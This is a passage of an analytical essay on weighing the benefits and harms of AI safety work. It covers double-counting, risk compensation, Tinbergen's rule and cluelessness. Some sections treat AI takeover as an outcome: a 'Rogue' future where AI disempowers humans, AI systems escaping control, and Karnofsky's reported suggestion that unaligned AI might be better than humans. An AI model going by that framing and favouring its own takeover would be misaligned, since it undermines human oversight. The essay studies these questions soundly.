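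Moral views also affect the figure. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that simple utilitarian reasoning, which counts everyone's welfare equally, is not enough to justify delay. A utilitarian could still defend delay by adding the premise that the AI systems people create won't be conscious in a way that matters morally, or that misaligned AI will cause immense suffering. Someone who rejects both premises may see less loss in a future that AI systems control. Someone who gives special weight to people alive today may also want to subtract the lives that earlier medical advances would have saved.

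The number of days is less open to moral dispute, but people disagree about how to count them. The forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* warns that progress compounds, so a small push now can have large consequences later. A commenter replied that compounding doesn't change the estimate if capabilities grow exponentially, because the time lost is the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress.

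Suppose that investment in AI is \$200 billion a year and grows by 20 percent annually, and that a discovery adds \$2 billion. After ten years the extra has grown to \$12.4 billion and total investment to \$1,238 billion, so the extra is still 1 percent of the total, or about 20 days' growth. The commenter's rule also holds on other growth curves, as long as the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. It can fail if the speed depends on something else, such as the supply of chips.

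### Counting each path once

The training method makes models more capable, so more capable models arrive sooner. An analyst could easily double-count by listing "more capable models" and "earlier arrival" as separate harms, because most of the harm from more capable models comes from their earlier arrival.

In the example, the gain in capability adds 0.001 points of risk even if the date stays the same. At 0.1 points a year, the 19 days add another 0.0052. The full cost of the capability gain is therefore 0.0062. There are two correct ways to enter it:

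- Put down 0.001 for capabilities, meaning their effect at a fixed date, and 0.0052 for the earlier date.
- Put down 0.0062 for capabilities, meaning their effect by every route, and nothing for the date.

Someone who mixes the two will count 0.0062 for capabilities and 0.0052 for the date, for a total of 0.0114. The net value then comes out at −0.0004 instead of 0.0048, so a good project looks harmful.

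Benefits can be double-counted too. If a method makes models more honest and honesty is part of alignment, a funder who credits the method with gains in both counts the honesty gain twice. Drawing the graph first helps, because an arrow from one listed variable to another means their effects may overlap.

### Adding the risk of extreme suffering

Suppose that the method also raises the risk of astronomical suffering by 0.00002 points, and that this outcome is $w$ times as bad as the catastrophes already counted. With a year's delay worth 0.1 points,

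$$V=0.0048-0.00002\,w$$

The net value is 0.0046 for someone with $w=10$, and the new term hardly matters. At $w=1{,}000$ it falls to −0.0152, so the project does more harm than good. The break-even weight is about 240.

A rise of 0.00002 points is one chance in five million. Nobody can confidently estimate such a small change in such a remote outcome. The best guess could as easily have been a fall of the same size, which would make the project worth 0.0248 to the person with the higher weight.

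### Interactions and responses

The first-order formula assumes that the value of one change doesn't depend on the others. If it does, each pair of variables that affect each other's value needs an extra term:

$$V\approx\sum_j v_j\,\Delta x_j+\sum_{j<k}v_{jk}\,\Delta x_j\,\Delta x_k$$

For instance, an improvement in alignment may do less good if powerful AI arrives sooner, because companies have less time to adopt the improvement. If each year of acceleration cancels 30 percent of the gain, the training method loses $0.3\times0.010\times0.052\approx0.00016$ points, about 3 percent of its net value of 0.0048.

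Suppose a funder supports 20 such projects, which together lower risk by 0.2 points and bring AI forward by a little over a year. The first-order estimate is 20 times as large, at 0.096. The interaction is 400 times as large, at 0.062, and cancels about two thirds of the first-order estimate. Interactions that matter little for one small project therefore matter a lot for a large programme, and adding up the estimates for separate grants can badly overstate what a field achieves.

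The formula works worst where a small change in risk changes a decision. In the earlier example of the dangerous valley, the developer released its system once the chance of catastrophe fell below 10 percent. Lowering that chance from 20 to 11 percent had no effect on society, but lowering it from 11 to 9 percent led to a release that left society worse off by 400 on average. A constant value per unit can't describe this pattern. It is better to list the possible decisions, estimate how likely the project makes each one, and value each as a whole.

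Companies may also respond to safer systems by taking more risks with them. *Notes on risk compensation* shows that this can offset the benefit of safety work partly, fully or more than fully. In the table for the training method, the relaxed precautions reduce the benefit by 0.002 points, a partial offset. If they reduced it by 0.012, the method would have no effect on catastrophe risk at a fixed date, and whether it did harm would usually depend on the 19 days.

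According to *Notes on risk compensation*, a lab could respond to safety improvements by taking enough extra risk to more than cancel the benefit, even if its own people would prefer having no AI to an existential catastrophe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives one reason to expect large offsets: selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Estimates that assume companies will keep their present precautions will therefore tend to be too favourable.

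### When the estimate may have the wrong sign

Each number in the calculation is uncertain, but some errors matter more than others, and some are correlated. For example, if few companies adopt the training method, it will do less for alignment but also less to make powerful AI arrive sooner. If low adoption reduces the benefit and the harm in the same proportion, the project's net effect is smaller but doesn't change from good to bad.

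Let $G$ be the gain at a fixed date and $K$ the cost of the earlier date. The uncertainty in the net value is

$$\mathrm{Var}(G-K)=\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(K)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,K)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two tend to be high together. Suppose that $G$ is 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.006, $K$ is 0.0052 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and both follow a bell curve. If the errors are independent, the project has a 25 percent chance of doing harm. That chance falls to 10 percent with a correlation of 0.8 and rises to 29 percent with a correlation of −0.5. The best guess of net value is 0.0048 in all three cases.

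Errors in the estimated effects on alignment and sales could plausibly be negatively correlated when the uncertainty is about how clever the method is. If it only makes models more pleasant to use, it increases sales a lot while doing little for alignment. An analyst who treated the errors as independent would then be too confident in the estimate of net value.

An estimate of net value should account for the size of a possible harm as well as its probability. A project with a 90 percent chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 10 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm will probably help, but its expected value is −1.1 units.

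To find out which input matters most, an analyst can vary one input at a time and keep the rest at their best guesses. The next table does this for the training method. The range for the number of days comes from the published estimates of algorithmic progress, and the other ranges are invented.

| Input | Range | Net value at the low end | Net value at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in catastrophe risk at a fixed date | 0.004 to 0.020 points | −0.0012 | 0.0148 |
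| Days by which powerful AI arrives sooner | 9 to 55 | 0.0075 | −0.0051 |
| Weight on astronomical suffering | 0 to 1,000 | 0.0048 | −0.0152 |
| Value of a year's delay | −0.1 to 1 point | 0.0152 | −0.0421 |

Any of the four could reverse the sign, but the value of a year's delay has by far the widest effect. More experiments with the method would narrow only the ranges in the top two rows. The value of a year's delay is the same for every project that moves the date by a few days at about the same time, so one careful study of it could improve hundreds of estimates. The weight on suffering is a moral judgement that more data about AI won't settle. Someone who can't settle on single numbers could repeat the sum for a set of them, which gives an imprecise expected value.

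### Replacement and displacement

The estimates so far assume that nobody else would have developed the method. If others would have, the project's counterfactual effects are smaller. This is called *replacement*, and it can reduce the benefit and the harm by different amounts.

| Share that others would have supplied anyway | Remaining cut in risk | Remaining acceleration | Break-even value of a year's delay |
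|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of both | 0.0025 points | 5 days | 0.19 points |
| 20% of the alignment gain, 75% of the efficiency gain | 0.008 points | 5 days | 0.61 points |
| 75% of the alignment gain, 20% of the efficiency gain | 0.0025 points | 15 days | 0.06 points |

Discounting the efficiency gain and the alignment gain equally, because others would have found them anyway, does not change the break-even rate. The project looks much better if commercial researchers would soon have found only the efficiency gain, and much worse if they would soon have found only the alignment gain.

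Future AI systems may also do the work later if people don't do it now. Some people argue that research on s-risks makes little difference now because aligned AI could take it over later. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* argues that anyone who accepts this should also discount alignment research, because OpenAI's alignment team, and to some extent Anthropic, planned to hand that over to AI too.

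The same post gives reasons for people to do some of both kinds of work themselves. They need practice to recognise good work when an AI produces it. They may learn that a problem is so hard that nobody should deploy certain systems. And a series of ever more capable AI systems could go badly wrong if it starts from poor human guidance. According to the post, alignment research is probably more likely to affect its own target than s-risk research is, but the gap is overstated.

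Replacement is harder to account for when many teams reason the same way. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own because others would soon have caused it. Suppose ten teams could each publish the same insight this year. If one holds back, another publishes within weeks, so each team is right that its own decision changes almost nothing. But if all ten held back, the insight might arrive a year later.

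Both figures are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A single team choosing for itself should use the few weeks. A funder who supports all ten, or a professional body writing a rule for them, should use the year. This is why the method starts by fixing the alternative, which has to be something the person deciding could bring about.

*Displacement* concerns the work people would have done without the project. If the team would otherwise have built a monitoring tool worth 0.007 points, choosing the training method, worth 0.0048, loses 0.0022 points, even though the method is better than doing nothing. If the project instead hires people away from capabilities research, it may get credit for slowing that research, but only to the extent that their old employer cannot replace them.

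The estimate also needs to account for how a grant changes other spending. When a public grant replaces company money, its effect is whatever the company does with the money it saves. The company might fund more safety research or a larger training run, and evaluators can't tell which from a description of the funded project.

### Tinbergen's rule

A team that cannot remove a side effect may be able to cancel it with another project. Economists faced a similar problem when governments had several goals and each policy affected all of them.

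Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, reversed the usual economic calculation. Where a forecaster works out employment from a known tax rate, a policymaker starts with target values, such as a desired level of employment, and solves for the settings of policy instruments, such as the tax rate. This generally takes as many independent instruments as there are targets. A government with fewer instruments usually cannot reach all of its targets at once, while one with more can reach them through several combinations and needs a further goal to choose between them.

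The rule allows every instrument to affect every target, as long as the instruments do so in different proportions. In causal inference terms, fat-handed interventions can be combined to change one variable and leave another unchanged.

Suppose that project A raises safety by 3 and capabilities by 2, while project B raises safety by 1 and lowers capabilities by 1. B might be an agreement that moves computing power from training new models to testing existing ones. If a funder pays for $a$ projects like A and $b$ like B, the totals are

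$$\text{safety}=3a+b,\qquad \text{capabilities}=2a-b$$

To leave capabilities unchanged, the funder needs $b=2a$. One A and two Bs then raise safety by $3+2=5$ and change capabilities by $2-2=0$.

The package's value doesn't depend on how much harm capabilities cause, which is often the hardest input to estimate. The next table gives each unit of safety a value of 1.

| Value of a unit of capabilities | A alone | Two Bs | The package |
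|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| +1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

People who disagree about capabilities can all support the package. But if capabilities are very harmful, as in the top row, the package does good only because the two Bs make up for A, and the funder would do better to pay for only the Bs. Including A makes sense if it is worthwhile by itself, if the Bs could not happen without it, or if someone who values it would not agree to the package otherwise.

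### Where the rule breaks down

Tinbergen's rule requires the instruments to be independent, and instruments that look different may not be. Tobin (1990), in *On the theory of macroeconomic policy*, argued that fiscal and monetary policy, the two standard tools for managing demand, cannot achieve both full employment and stable prices. They affect those two goals in the same proportions, apart from small and temporary effects on exchange rates. The balance between them does affect how a country divides its output between investment and consumption. Instruments can therefore be independent for one pair of targets and not for another.

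Two training methods could raise safety and capabilities in the same ratio. If one raises safety by 3 and capabilities by 2, and the other raises them by 6 and 4, no combination of the two will raise safety without also raising capabilities.

Even when the projects are independent, the solution may be impossible to carry out. Suppose the second project raised both safety and capabilities by 1. Reaching a safety gain of 5 with no change in capabilities would then take five of project A and *minus ten* of the second. A funder could get part of the way by closing existing projects of the second kind, but cannot run a negative number of new ones. In practice, cancelling a gain in capabilities usually takes at least one project that slows capabilities down.

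The calculation for A and B also assumes that the funder knows their effects. If each B turned out not to slow capabilities, the package would raise safety by 5 and capabilities by 2. With capabilities at −4 per unit, the package's value would be −3 instead of 5. B's effect is probably less certain than A's, because a company can measure a gain in training efficiency but has to guess how much faster it would have moved without an agreement.

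Tobin recommends that policymakers who are unsure of their instruments' effects diversify, as portfolio managers do. If the effect of one large project has a standard deviation of 2, replacing it with two half-sized projects with independent errors reduces that to about 1.4. Diversifying doesn't reduce errors that the projects share. For example, a hundred projects that all make powerful AI arrive sooner would all do harm if a year's delay turned out to be worth more than their funders thought.

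Adding the effects together may also give the wrong total. A's capability gain could spread to every developer once someone publishes it, while B slows only the companies that signed the agreement. B's slowdown could also end if the agreement lapses, whereas A's gain is permanent. The figures for A and B may themselves become wrong once people act on them. Tobin notes that policy rules cannot stay the same when the structure of the economy changes. Similarly, a company that expects a slowdown might speed up its training before the agreement takes effect.

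Finally, someone has to control both projects. A research team can publish A by itself, but B needs the consent of several companies. If there is a 60 percent chance that both Bs go ahead and otherwise neither does, the team should expect a safety gain of 4.2 and a capabilities gain of 0.8. With each unit of capabilities valued at −4, the expected value is 1, compared with 5 if both Bs were certain. If the team can wait and publish A only once the agreement is in force, it avoids the risk of publishing A without the Bs. Tobin thought that Tinbergen's theory needed extending to coordination among nations, which control different instruments and may want different things. AI companies and governments are in much the same position.

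### A package for alignment and s-risk

People disagree about whether alignment research raises or lowers s-risk. Gloor suggests that those who care about the long-term future support a set of projects that aims at successful alignment and also lowers s-risk on balance, without trying to settle that question. He expects the best work aimed at reducing s-risk to affect it more than alignment research does, so this work could outweigh any harm from the alignment research.

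The earlier alignment programme lowers extinction risk by 2 points and either raises or lowers s-risk by 0.01 points. If we add targeted work that lowers s-risk by 0.02 points, the package lowers s-risk by either 0.01 or 0.03 points. For someone who thinks astronomical suffering is 1,000 times as bad as extinction, the alignment programme alone is worth either −8 or 12, but the package is worth either 12 or 32. For someone who thinks it is 10 times as bad, the package is worth about 2 in either case.

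The proposal is partly a bargain between people with different values. Someone who uses the weight of 1,000 would do better still by spending everything on targeted work, but doesn't control everyone else's money. Gloor argues that people can have reasons to cooperate even if they don't share the view that suffering matters most. They may be uncertain about their own values, or think it right to avoid greatly harming what others care about when they can do so without giving up too much.

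Gloor thinks that sidestepping the question makes most sense when the targeted measures will be reasonably effective at the time they matter, and when more research on the original question would achieve little. The first condition is hard to meet because, as he says, reducing s-risks takes predictions about a drastically changed world, well beyond what research on forecasting supports. He therefore suggests concentrating on the goals of the AI systems that people build next, because agents tend to pursue their goals in many different circumstances. If nobody can yet identify a targeted measure that works, though, the package consists of an alignment programme and the hope that such a measure will be found.

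### What people can measure

Guest and colleagues point out that usefulness is easier to measure than risk. Developers quickly hear from users and can check benchmark scores. The chance of a large-scale disaster depends on rare circumstances and on how a system interacts with the outside world. A careful team may therefore know its method's efficiency gain to within a few percent but have only a rough idea of how much the method reduces catastrophe risk. If the team leaves out whatever it can't measure, its estimate of net value will omit the risk reduction that was the reason for the project.

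Benchmarks cover only a method's effect on a model, so it also helps to measure adoption. A method that halves one type of failure but is used in only a tenth of the relevant systems prevents about a twentieth of those failures, if they are spread evenly across those systems. Surveys and published safety reports could show whether companies that adopt a method drop other precautions.

Past cases can help estimate a project's effects on investment and on when powerful AI arrives. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. He thought a 2 to 5 percent rise in total investment might bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one if the rise lasted only a year. His critic guessed that money drawn in by ChatGPT sped up AI three to five times as much as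 other AI investment, because more of it went directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. These are guesses about one famous product, but they suggest that exceptional evidence is needed to claim that an ordinary safety project makes powerful AI arrive a year sooner.

Christiano also worried about analysts who attribute a large effect to every event they study, until the effects add up to far more than the total variation. But he noted, in his critic's favour, that independent influences partly cancel. If a hundred of them each move investment up or down by \$10 billion, the typical variation is only \$100 billion, not \$1 trillion. A \$10 billion effect from one product is therefore more plausible than it sounds.

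The remaining inputs have to come from expert judgement. Guest and colleagues suggest that funders publish their general approach so that others can find faults in it, and have outside experts criticise each project. Experts who estimate each input separately, before seeing the total, are less able to adjust the numbers to suit a conclusion they already favour.

A controlled trial would in principle avoid most of this by measuring the effect of the whole project, as a trial could for the diet and exercise regime in Etievant and Viallon's example. But we can't run such a trial, because there is only one world. If the risk of catastrophe were 10 percent, reliably detecting a cut of 0.01 percentage points would take roughly 140 million worlds with the project and as many without it.

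Assigning the method to some companies and not others wouldn't solve the problem, because the companies compete and copy one another, and a catastrophe caused by one would affect them all. Researchers can run trials on single arrows of the graph. For example, they can randomly assign the method to training runs and measure honesty and coding ability, or show a reassuring safety report to randomly chosen managers and see whether they approve a riskier release. They can't run a comparable experiment to measure the value of a year's delay.

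## When the sign of the net effect cannot be determined

Without an experiment to measure the value of a year's delay, an analyst has to choose a figure. If the evidence doesn't favour any one figure, and a project looks good under some defensible figures but bad under others, the analyst's choice decides the result. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*, which means being unable to tell whether an action does more good than harm once all its effects are counted.

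In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished simple from complex cluelessness. Suppose you help a stranger across a road. You delay a few drivers, which changes whom they meet and, eventually, who is born. One of those people might become a tyrant or stop one, but you have no reason to expect either more than the other. This is *simple cluelessness*, and it seems reasonable to ignore it. In *complex cluelessness*, you have weighty reasons to expect good effects and weighty reasons to expect bad ones, but no principled way to balance them.

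The hypothetical training method looks like a complex case. There are specific arguments that it lowers the risk of an AI takeover, and equally specific ones that it makes powerful AI arrive sooner and makes AI more useful to dictators, so an analyst can't dismiss these effects as mere possibilities.

### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni argues that anyone who tries to improve the future as a whole faces a problem beyond ordinary uncertainty. Someone who rolls a die doesn't know which number will come up, but can list all six. Nobody can list the ways that the future might go, and DiGiovanni calls this *unawareness*. His 2025 argument has four premises:

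1. We have never thought of many of the possibilities that determine whether an action improves the future, and we know the rest only as broad categories.
2. Any exact estimate of the action's expected value is therefore arbitrary, because we have no more reason to choose it than many others.
3. We should represent expected value as a set of numbers, one for each way of making our vague beliefs exact.
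4. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every member of that set of beliefs.

He then argues that no two options pass this test, so comparing any safety project with doing nothing fails it too. The conclusion applies only to *impartial altruism*, which gives weight to everyone an action affects, however distant in space or time. It does not affect other reasons for acting, such as honesty and care for one's family.

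The first premise covers two difficulties, one of which is that people don't discover considerations at random. Someone eager to act may notice more reasons for acting, and what anyone finds depends on what they happen to read and whom they talk to. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds learns that the campaign might help misaligned AI to win people's sympathy and take over. How much worse they should now expect the undiscovered considerations to be, if at all, depends on two probabilities that nobody knows: the chance of coming across this idea if those considerations are mostly good, and the chance if they are mostly bad.

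The categories people do know are also very broad. Suppose the two kinds of AI takeover mentioned earlier, one that leaves only paperclips and one that leaves humans one percent, have values of 0 and 10. Someone who gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 will value a takeover at 2, while someone who reverses the weights will value it at 8. Using narrower categories only partly solves this problem. Twenty yes-or-no questions about the future produce more than a million categories, and each still contains better and worse futures.

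If $P$ is the set of beliefs that someone has no good reason to rule out, option $A$ is better than option $B$ when

$$\mathrm{EV}_p(A)>\mathrm{EV}_p(B)\quad\text{for every } p\in P$$

Two options can be comparable even when their ranges of value overlap, because each comparison uses the same beliefs $p$ for both. If $A$ is worth between 1 and 5 and $B$ between 0 and 4, $A$ is better as long as it is worth more than $B$ under every $p$ in $P$.

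The net value of the training method ran from −0.0421 to 0.0152 points as its inputs varied. In an ordinary sensitivity analysis, an analyst would identify the most influential input and keep the best guess in the meantime. Under DiGiovanni's rule, if nobody has grounds for narrowing the input ranges, the method is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

### Incomparable options and equally good ones

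Two options can be neither better nor worse than each other without being equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. For example, if someone adds a penny to one of two \$20 notes, you should take that note. But if you can't decide between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician, an extra \$10 a year for doctors probably won't make the choice clear.

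Suppose a project's advantage over doing nothing ranges from −5 to 3 across the members of $P$. An improvement worth 1 changes the range to −4 to 4, so the project and doing nothing remain incomparable. If the advantage had been exactly zero on every member, the same improvement would have made the project better than doing nothing. DiGiovanni's conclusion therefore doesn't require the good and bad effects of every project to balance exactly, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. For the same reason, weak evidence in a project's favour can't settle the comparison.

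The rule has some odd consequences. Imagine that $P$ has only two members, one hopeful and one gloomy.

| Option | Value on the hopeful beliefs | Value on the gloomy beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Project A | 1 | 1 |
| Project B | 10 | −10 |

Project A is better than doing nothing, and project B isn't, because the sign of its net effect is unclear. But A isn't better than B, because B does much more good if the hopeful beliefs are right. So a project that does more good than harm isn't necessarily better than one whose sign is unclear.

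Displacement makes this worse. If running A stops somebody else from running B, A's total effect is $1-10=-9$ on the hopeful beliefs and $1+10=11$ on the gloomy ones. A is then no longer better than doing nothing, even though B wasn't better than doing nothing either.

### Four futures and a table of guesses

DiGiovanni applies the rule to one kind of AI safety research. He assumes that the research matters mainly by changing which of four long-run outcomes becomes permanent:

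- **Rogue:** AI systems that have disempowered humans fix their own values in place and then colonise space.
- **Benevolent:** relatively benevolent humans do the same with their values.
- **Malevolent:** relatively malevolent humans do so.
- **Other:** everything else, including a future in which nobody from Earth colonises space.

The research has a net effect of

$$\Delta V=\sum_{k}\Delta p_k\,V_k$$

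where $\Delta p_k$ is the change in the probability of outcome $k$ and $V_k$ is that outcome's value. The four changes in probability must add up to zero, since one outcome can become less likely only if others become more likely. DiGiovanni gives these ranges:

| Outcome | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
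| Other | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

Suppose the research works as intended and cuts the probability of Rogue by 0.020. Benevolent gains 0.010 of this, Other 0.009 and Malevolent 0.001. With values of 0.7 for Rogue, 2 for Benevolent, 0 for Other and −0.2 for Malevolent, the net effect is

$$-0.020(0.7)+0.010(2)+0.009(0)+0.001(-0.2)=+0.0058$$

Now lower the value of Benevolent to 0.2, the bottom of its range, and change nothing else:

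$$-0.020(0.7)+0.010(0.2)+0.009(0)+0.001(-0.2)=-0.0122$$

The sign of the net effect changes when the value of Benevolent falls below 1.42. The research was equally successful above and below that value, so this is a failure of outcome robustness.

Implementation robustness can fail too. Suppose the research cuts the probability of Rogue by only 0.002, and the values are 0.1 for Rogue, 0.6 for Benevolent and −0.2 for Other. If Benevolent gains the whole 0.002, the net effect is

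$$-0.002(0.1)+0.002(0.6)=+0.0010$$

If Benevolent gains only 0.0004 and Other gains the remaining 0.0016, it is

$$-0.002(0.1)+0.0004(0.6)+0.0016(-0.2)\approx-0.0003$$

The research would have averted the same expected number of AI takeovers, but most of them would have been replaced by something slightly worse. The research does harm if more than five eighths of the probability taken from Rogue goes to Other.

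In a further comparison, the research raises the probability of Rogue by 0.005 instead of lowering it by 0.005, and the net effect falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045. DiGiovanni uses this to illustrate research that backfires on its target, but he sets the value of Rogue to zero here, so making Rogue more likely does not itself lower the net effect. The net effect falls because Other, which has a value of 0.5, becomes less likely by 0.020 instead of 0.010.

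DiGiovanni says that he pulled the numbers "out of thin air", and that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for more precise ones. Invented numbers can still show that "this research makes an AI takeover less likely" doesn't entail "this research does good", and how little it takes for the first to be true and the second false. But the argument needs the real ranges to be wide enough to include both positive and negative values, and invented numbers can't establish that.

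The table also depends on DiGiovanni's simplifying assumption that the value of each outcome can vary independently of the others. Some unknown facts could affect several values at once. For example, if colonising space turned out to be far less valuable than people expect, Rogue and Benevolent might both lose nine tenths of their value. In the first calculation, Rogue would fall from 0.7 to 0.07 and Benevolent from 2 to 0.2, and the net effect would be +0.0004, so its sign would not change. Evidence that the values tend to move together would be a reason to remove some of the worst combinations from the set.

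### Conclusions that have reversed before

To support wide ranges, DiGiovanni points to cases in which a new consideration reversed the apparent effect of an action:

- Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never have considered the benefits of science. Greaves and William MacAskill give this example in a 2021 paper.
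- Warning people about the dangers of advanced AI seemed clearly good, but it may have helped to bring about some of the companies now building it.
- Teaching people that farmed animals are intelligent seems kind. But if people respond by eating less intelligent animals that are also smaller, more animals will suffer.
- Technological progress has mostly been good for humans. It looks bad if its main effect now is to speed up AI, and good again if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that faster progress lowers the total risk of catastrophe.

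A project's estimated net effect can change from positive to negative without anyone discovering a new harm, if the project turns out to be even slightly less valuable than the one it displaces.

These cases show that such reversals happen, but not how often. DiGiovanni chose them because they reversed, and a fair estimate would also count the conclusions that survived. As an example of one that survived, Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could have guessed that peace, wisdom and philosophical reflection were worth promoting, and would probably have been right. DiGiovanni replies that this altruist needed to predict only two centuries of human life on Earth, where familiar social forces still determined most of what happened. He adds that once animals count, factory farming makes even those two centuries look worse. The reply is reasonable, but most of his own examples also concern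 human affairs over a few decades or centuries, so they are equally weak evidence about the very distant future.

### Karnofsky on how alignment research can backfire

People inside AI companies also worry that safety work could do harm. In his October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Holden Karnofsky listed several ways this could happen with alignment research. Some were familiar, such as rivalry between approaches, false security, bad principals and cruel rulers. He also suggested that without alignment, AI systems might have turned out better than us, in which case alignment would keep "intellectually unsophisticated" humans in charge of the universe forever.

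Small things could matter as well. Karnofsky had heard many stories of someone who did excellent safety work but badly annoyed one important person.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought some safety work was about 60 percent likely to look good in 20 to 50 years, if it made any difference. Karnofsky agreed that such odds are more reasonable for a narrower goal. But he said most people enter the field to affect the next several billion years, and he thought the odds for that were worse than 51 to 49. He expected further reflection to move them towards "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount. He still called AI safety a great cause and said he was excited to work in it.

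If a project has a 50.1 percent chance of doing 1,000,000 units of good and a 49.9 percent chance of doing as much harm, its expected value is 2,000 units, so even a tiny edge can justify a career when the stakes are high enough. DiGiovanni does not draw this conclusion, and would ask why the figure should be 50.1 percent and not 49.9. If the evidence allows anything from 45 to 55 percent, the expected value could be anywhere from −100,000 to 100,000 units, and larger stakes only widen that range.

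In *Quotes*, DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh such harms against the benefits without making an arbitrary choice. He also quotes an interview with Helen Toner that gives an example. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands may make it easier to prevent AI systems from escaping human control, but it also gives those few people dangerous power. Wiblin observed that equally well-informed people disagree about the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, with estimates ranging from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose a policy halves that risk and adds one percentage point to the risk of an equally bad dictatorship. It lowers the total risk by 24 percentage points on the highest estimate and raises it by 0.95 percentage points on the lowest.

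### Whether the estimates have to be so vague

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) restates his argument and collects objections to it. One group of objections is that people can make better estimates than he allows.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that beliefs can be imprecise, but only within limits. They write that no reasonable set of beliefs includes one on which spending on AI safety saves only 0.001 lives per \$100. DiGiovanni replies that this understates how much such spending could backfire. The floor rules out every negative value. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, 0.001 lives corresponds to a net cut in extinction risk of one in eight trillion. A net rise of that size would be just as tiny, so the floor's small size doesn't justify it, and Greaves and MacAskill need evidence about the direction of the effect.

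Others think that imprecise beliefs are irrational. In a 2019 comment on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, Halstead wrote that there are strong arguments for exact probabilities. He added that similar reasoning would leave him clueless about his own interests, yet he did not intend to walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. DiGiovanni accepts that everyday choices are different. We know how sandwiches and traffic work, and long experience has confirmed it, but we have no such experience of superintelligent AI or the colonisation of space. This answers the point about traffic but not the general case for exact probabilities.

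One argument in that general case is the *money pump*. Suppose A and B are incomparable, and A-plus is A with a small bonus but is still incomparable with B. You could swap A-plus for B, because neither is better, and then swap B for A for the same reason. You would end up with A when you could have kept A-plus. DiGiovanni replies that this assumes people must make each choice without considering earlier ones, which he finds less plausible than his own premise. Someone who remembers giving up A-plus can refuse to swap B for A.

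Forecasting records provide more direct evidence. The best forecasters of political events do much better than chance, often without tracing every cause. DiGiovanni grants that intuition can draw on more than people can put into words, but wars and elections depend on fairly familiar human behaviour. On risks from AI, skilled forecasters' estimates differ by several orders of magnitude even after long debate. Their record is therefore much better evidence for their predictions about the next few years than for any judgment about whether a project improves the whole future.

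If nobody can choose a single estimate, averaging them doesn't settle the sign either, because the average depends on which combinations DiGiovanni happened to write down. The six results in his table average about −0.0016, which would count against the research. Without the −0.0122, the other five average +0.0005, which would count in its favour. Weighting the results by plausibility would be better, but DiGiovanni thinks the choice of weights would be just as arbitrary as the choice of a single estimate. When a commenter on *Cluelessness* suggested taking the expected value of the range, he replied that having no non-arbitrary way to do this was "the whole problem".

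### Cancelling the unknowns, or acting anyway

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether unforeseen effects are good or bad on balance doesn't make them cancel out, so it doesn't justify treating them as zero and deciding on the basis of the rest. Suppose they did cancel, and someone then discovered a new way for a project to backfire. That should change our view of what else we've missed, and it would be a coincidence if the reasons for more pessimism and those for more optimism were exactly equal.

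A commenter on *Cluelessness* welcomed this because new information about the direction of our errors would let us correct for them. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions and doesn't indicate what the overall correction should be. Even a small known benefit is enough to decide the matter if the unknown effects cancel, but not if they are indeterminate.

The same commenter argued that cluelessness never affects what we should do. We should choose whatever looks best if we aren't clueless, and we lose nothing by choosing it if we are, because then no option is better. This works for someone who cares only about the total good, but most people also have other values, which DiGiovanni thinks can still guide them. For example, someone who neglects their children to work on AI safety, purely because of its effect on the far future, would lose that excuse if they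 were clueless about the effect. The commenter replied that honesty is no safer a guide, because it might also have terrible distant effects. But that would matter only to people who are honest because of the consequences, and many people are honest for other reasons.

### Leaving the decision to wiser successors

If we can't tell which projects do good, we could gain money, influence and knowledge now and let better-informed people decide later. DiGiovanni doubts that this avoids the problem. People who try to gain influence over AI may strengthen the companies they worry about, and they can't be sure that their successors will share their values.

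Saving money quietly is less risky, but other donors may copy the decision and miss an urgent opportunity. More research may lead people to favour a worse project than they would otherwise have chosen. Some of these harms are far-fetched, but DiGiovanni argues that the expected benefit, a wiser choice later, is speculative too.

Karnofsky made a related point about policy in the 80,000 Hours interview. Companies and charities often try to keep their options open, but giving a government the power to choose later is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office or what they will want.

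The strongest version of the strategy combines saving with research on the inputs that matter most, for example to narrow the estimates of how much a year's delay is worth. Such research has a clear purpose even if DiGiovanni is right, since he accepts that better evidence could make some options comparable. But his rule again doesn't determine whether doing the research now is better than not doing it.

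### Bracketing

*Bracketing* means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding on the basis of the others. A donor might know that malaria nets save children's lives but not know how the nets affect the far future. Under bracketing, the donor should buy the nets. The assumption is only that the far-future effects provide no reason either way, not that they add up to zero.

The main difficulty with bracketing is deciding which effects to group together. DiGiovanni points out that a donor could just as well single out one possible future with an enormous number of happy people, which the donation might make less likely, and bracket everything else, including the children. Bracketing would then count against the nets, so anyone using it needs a reason to prefer one grouping to another.

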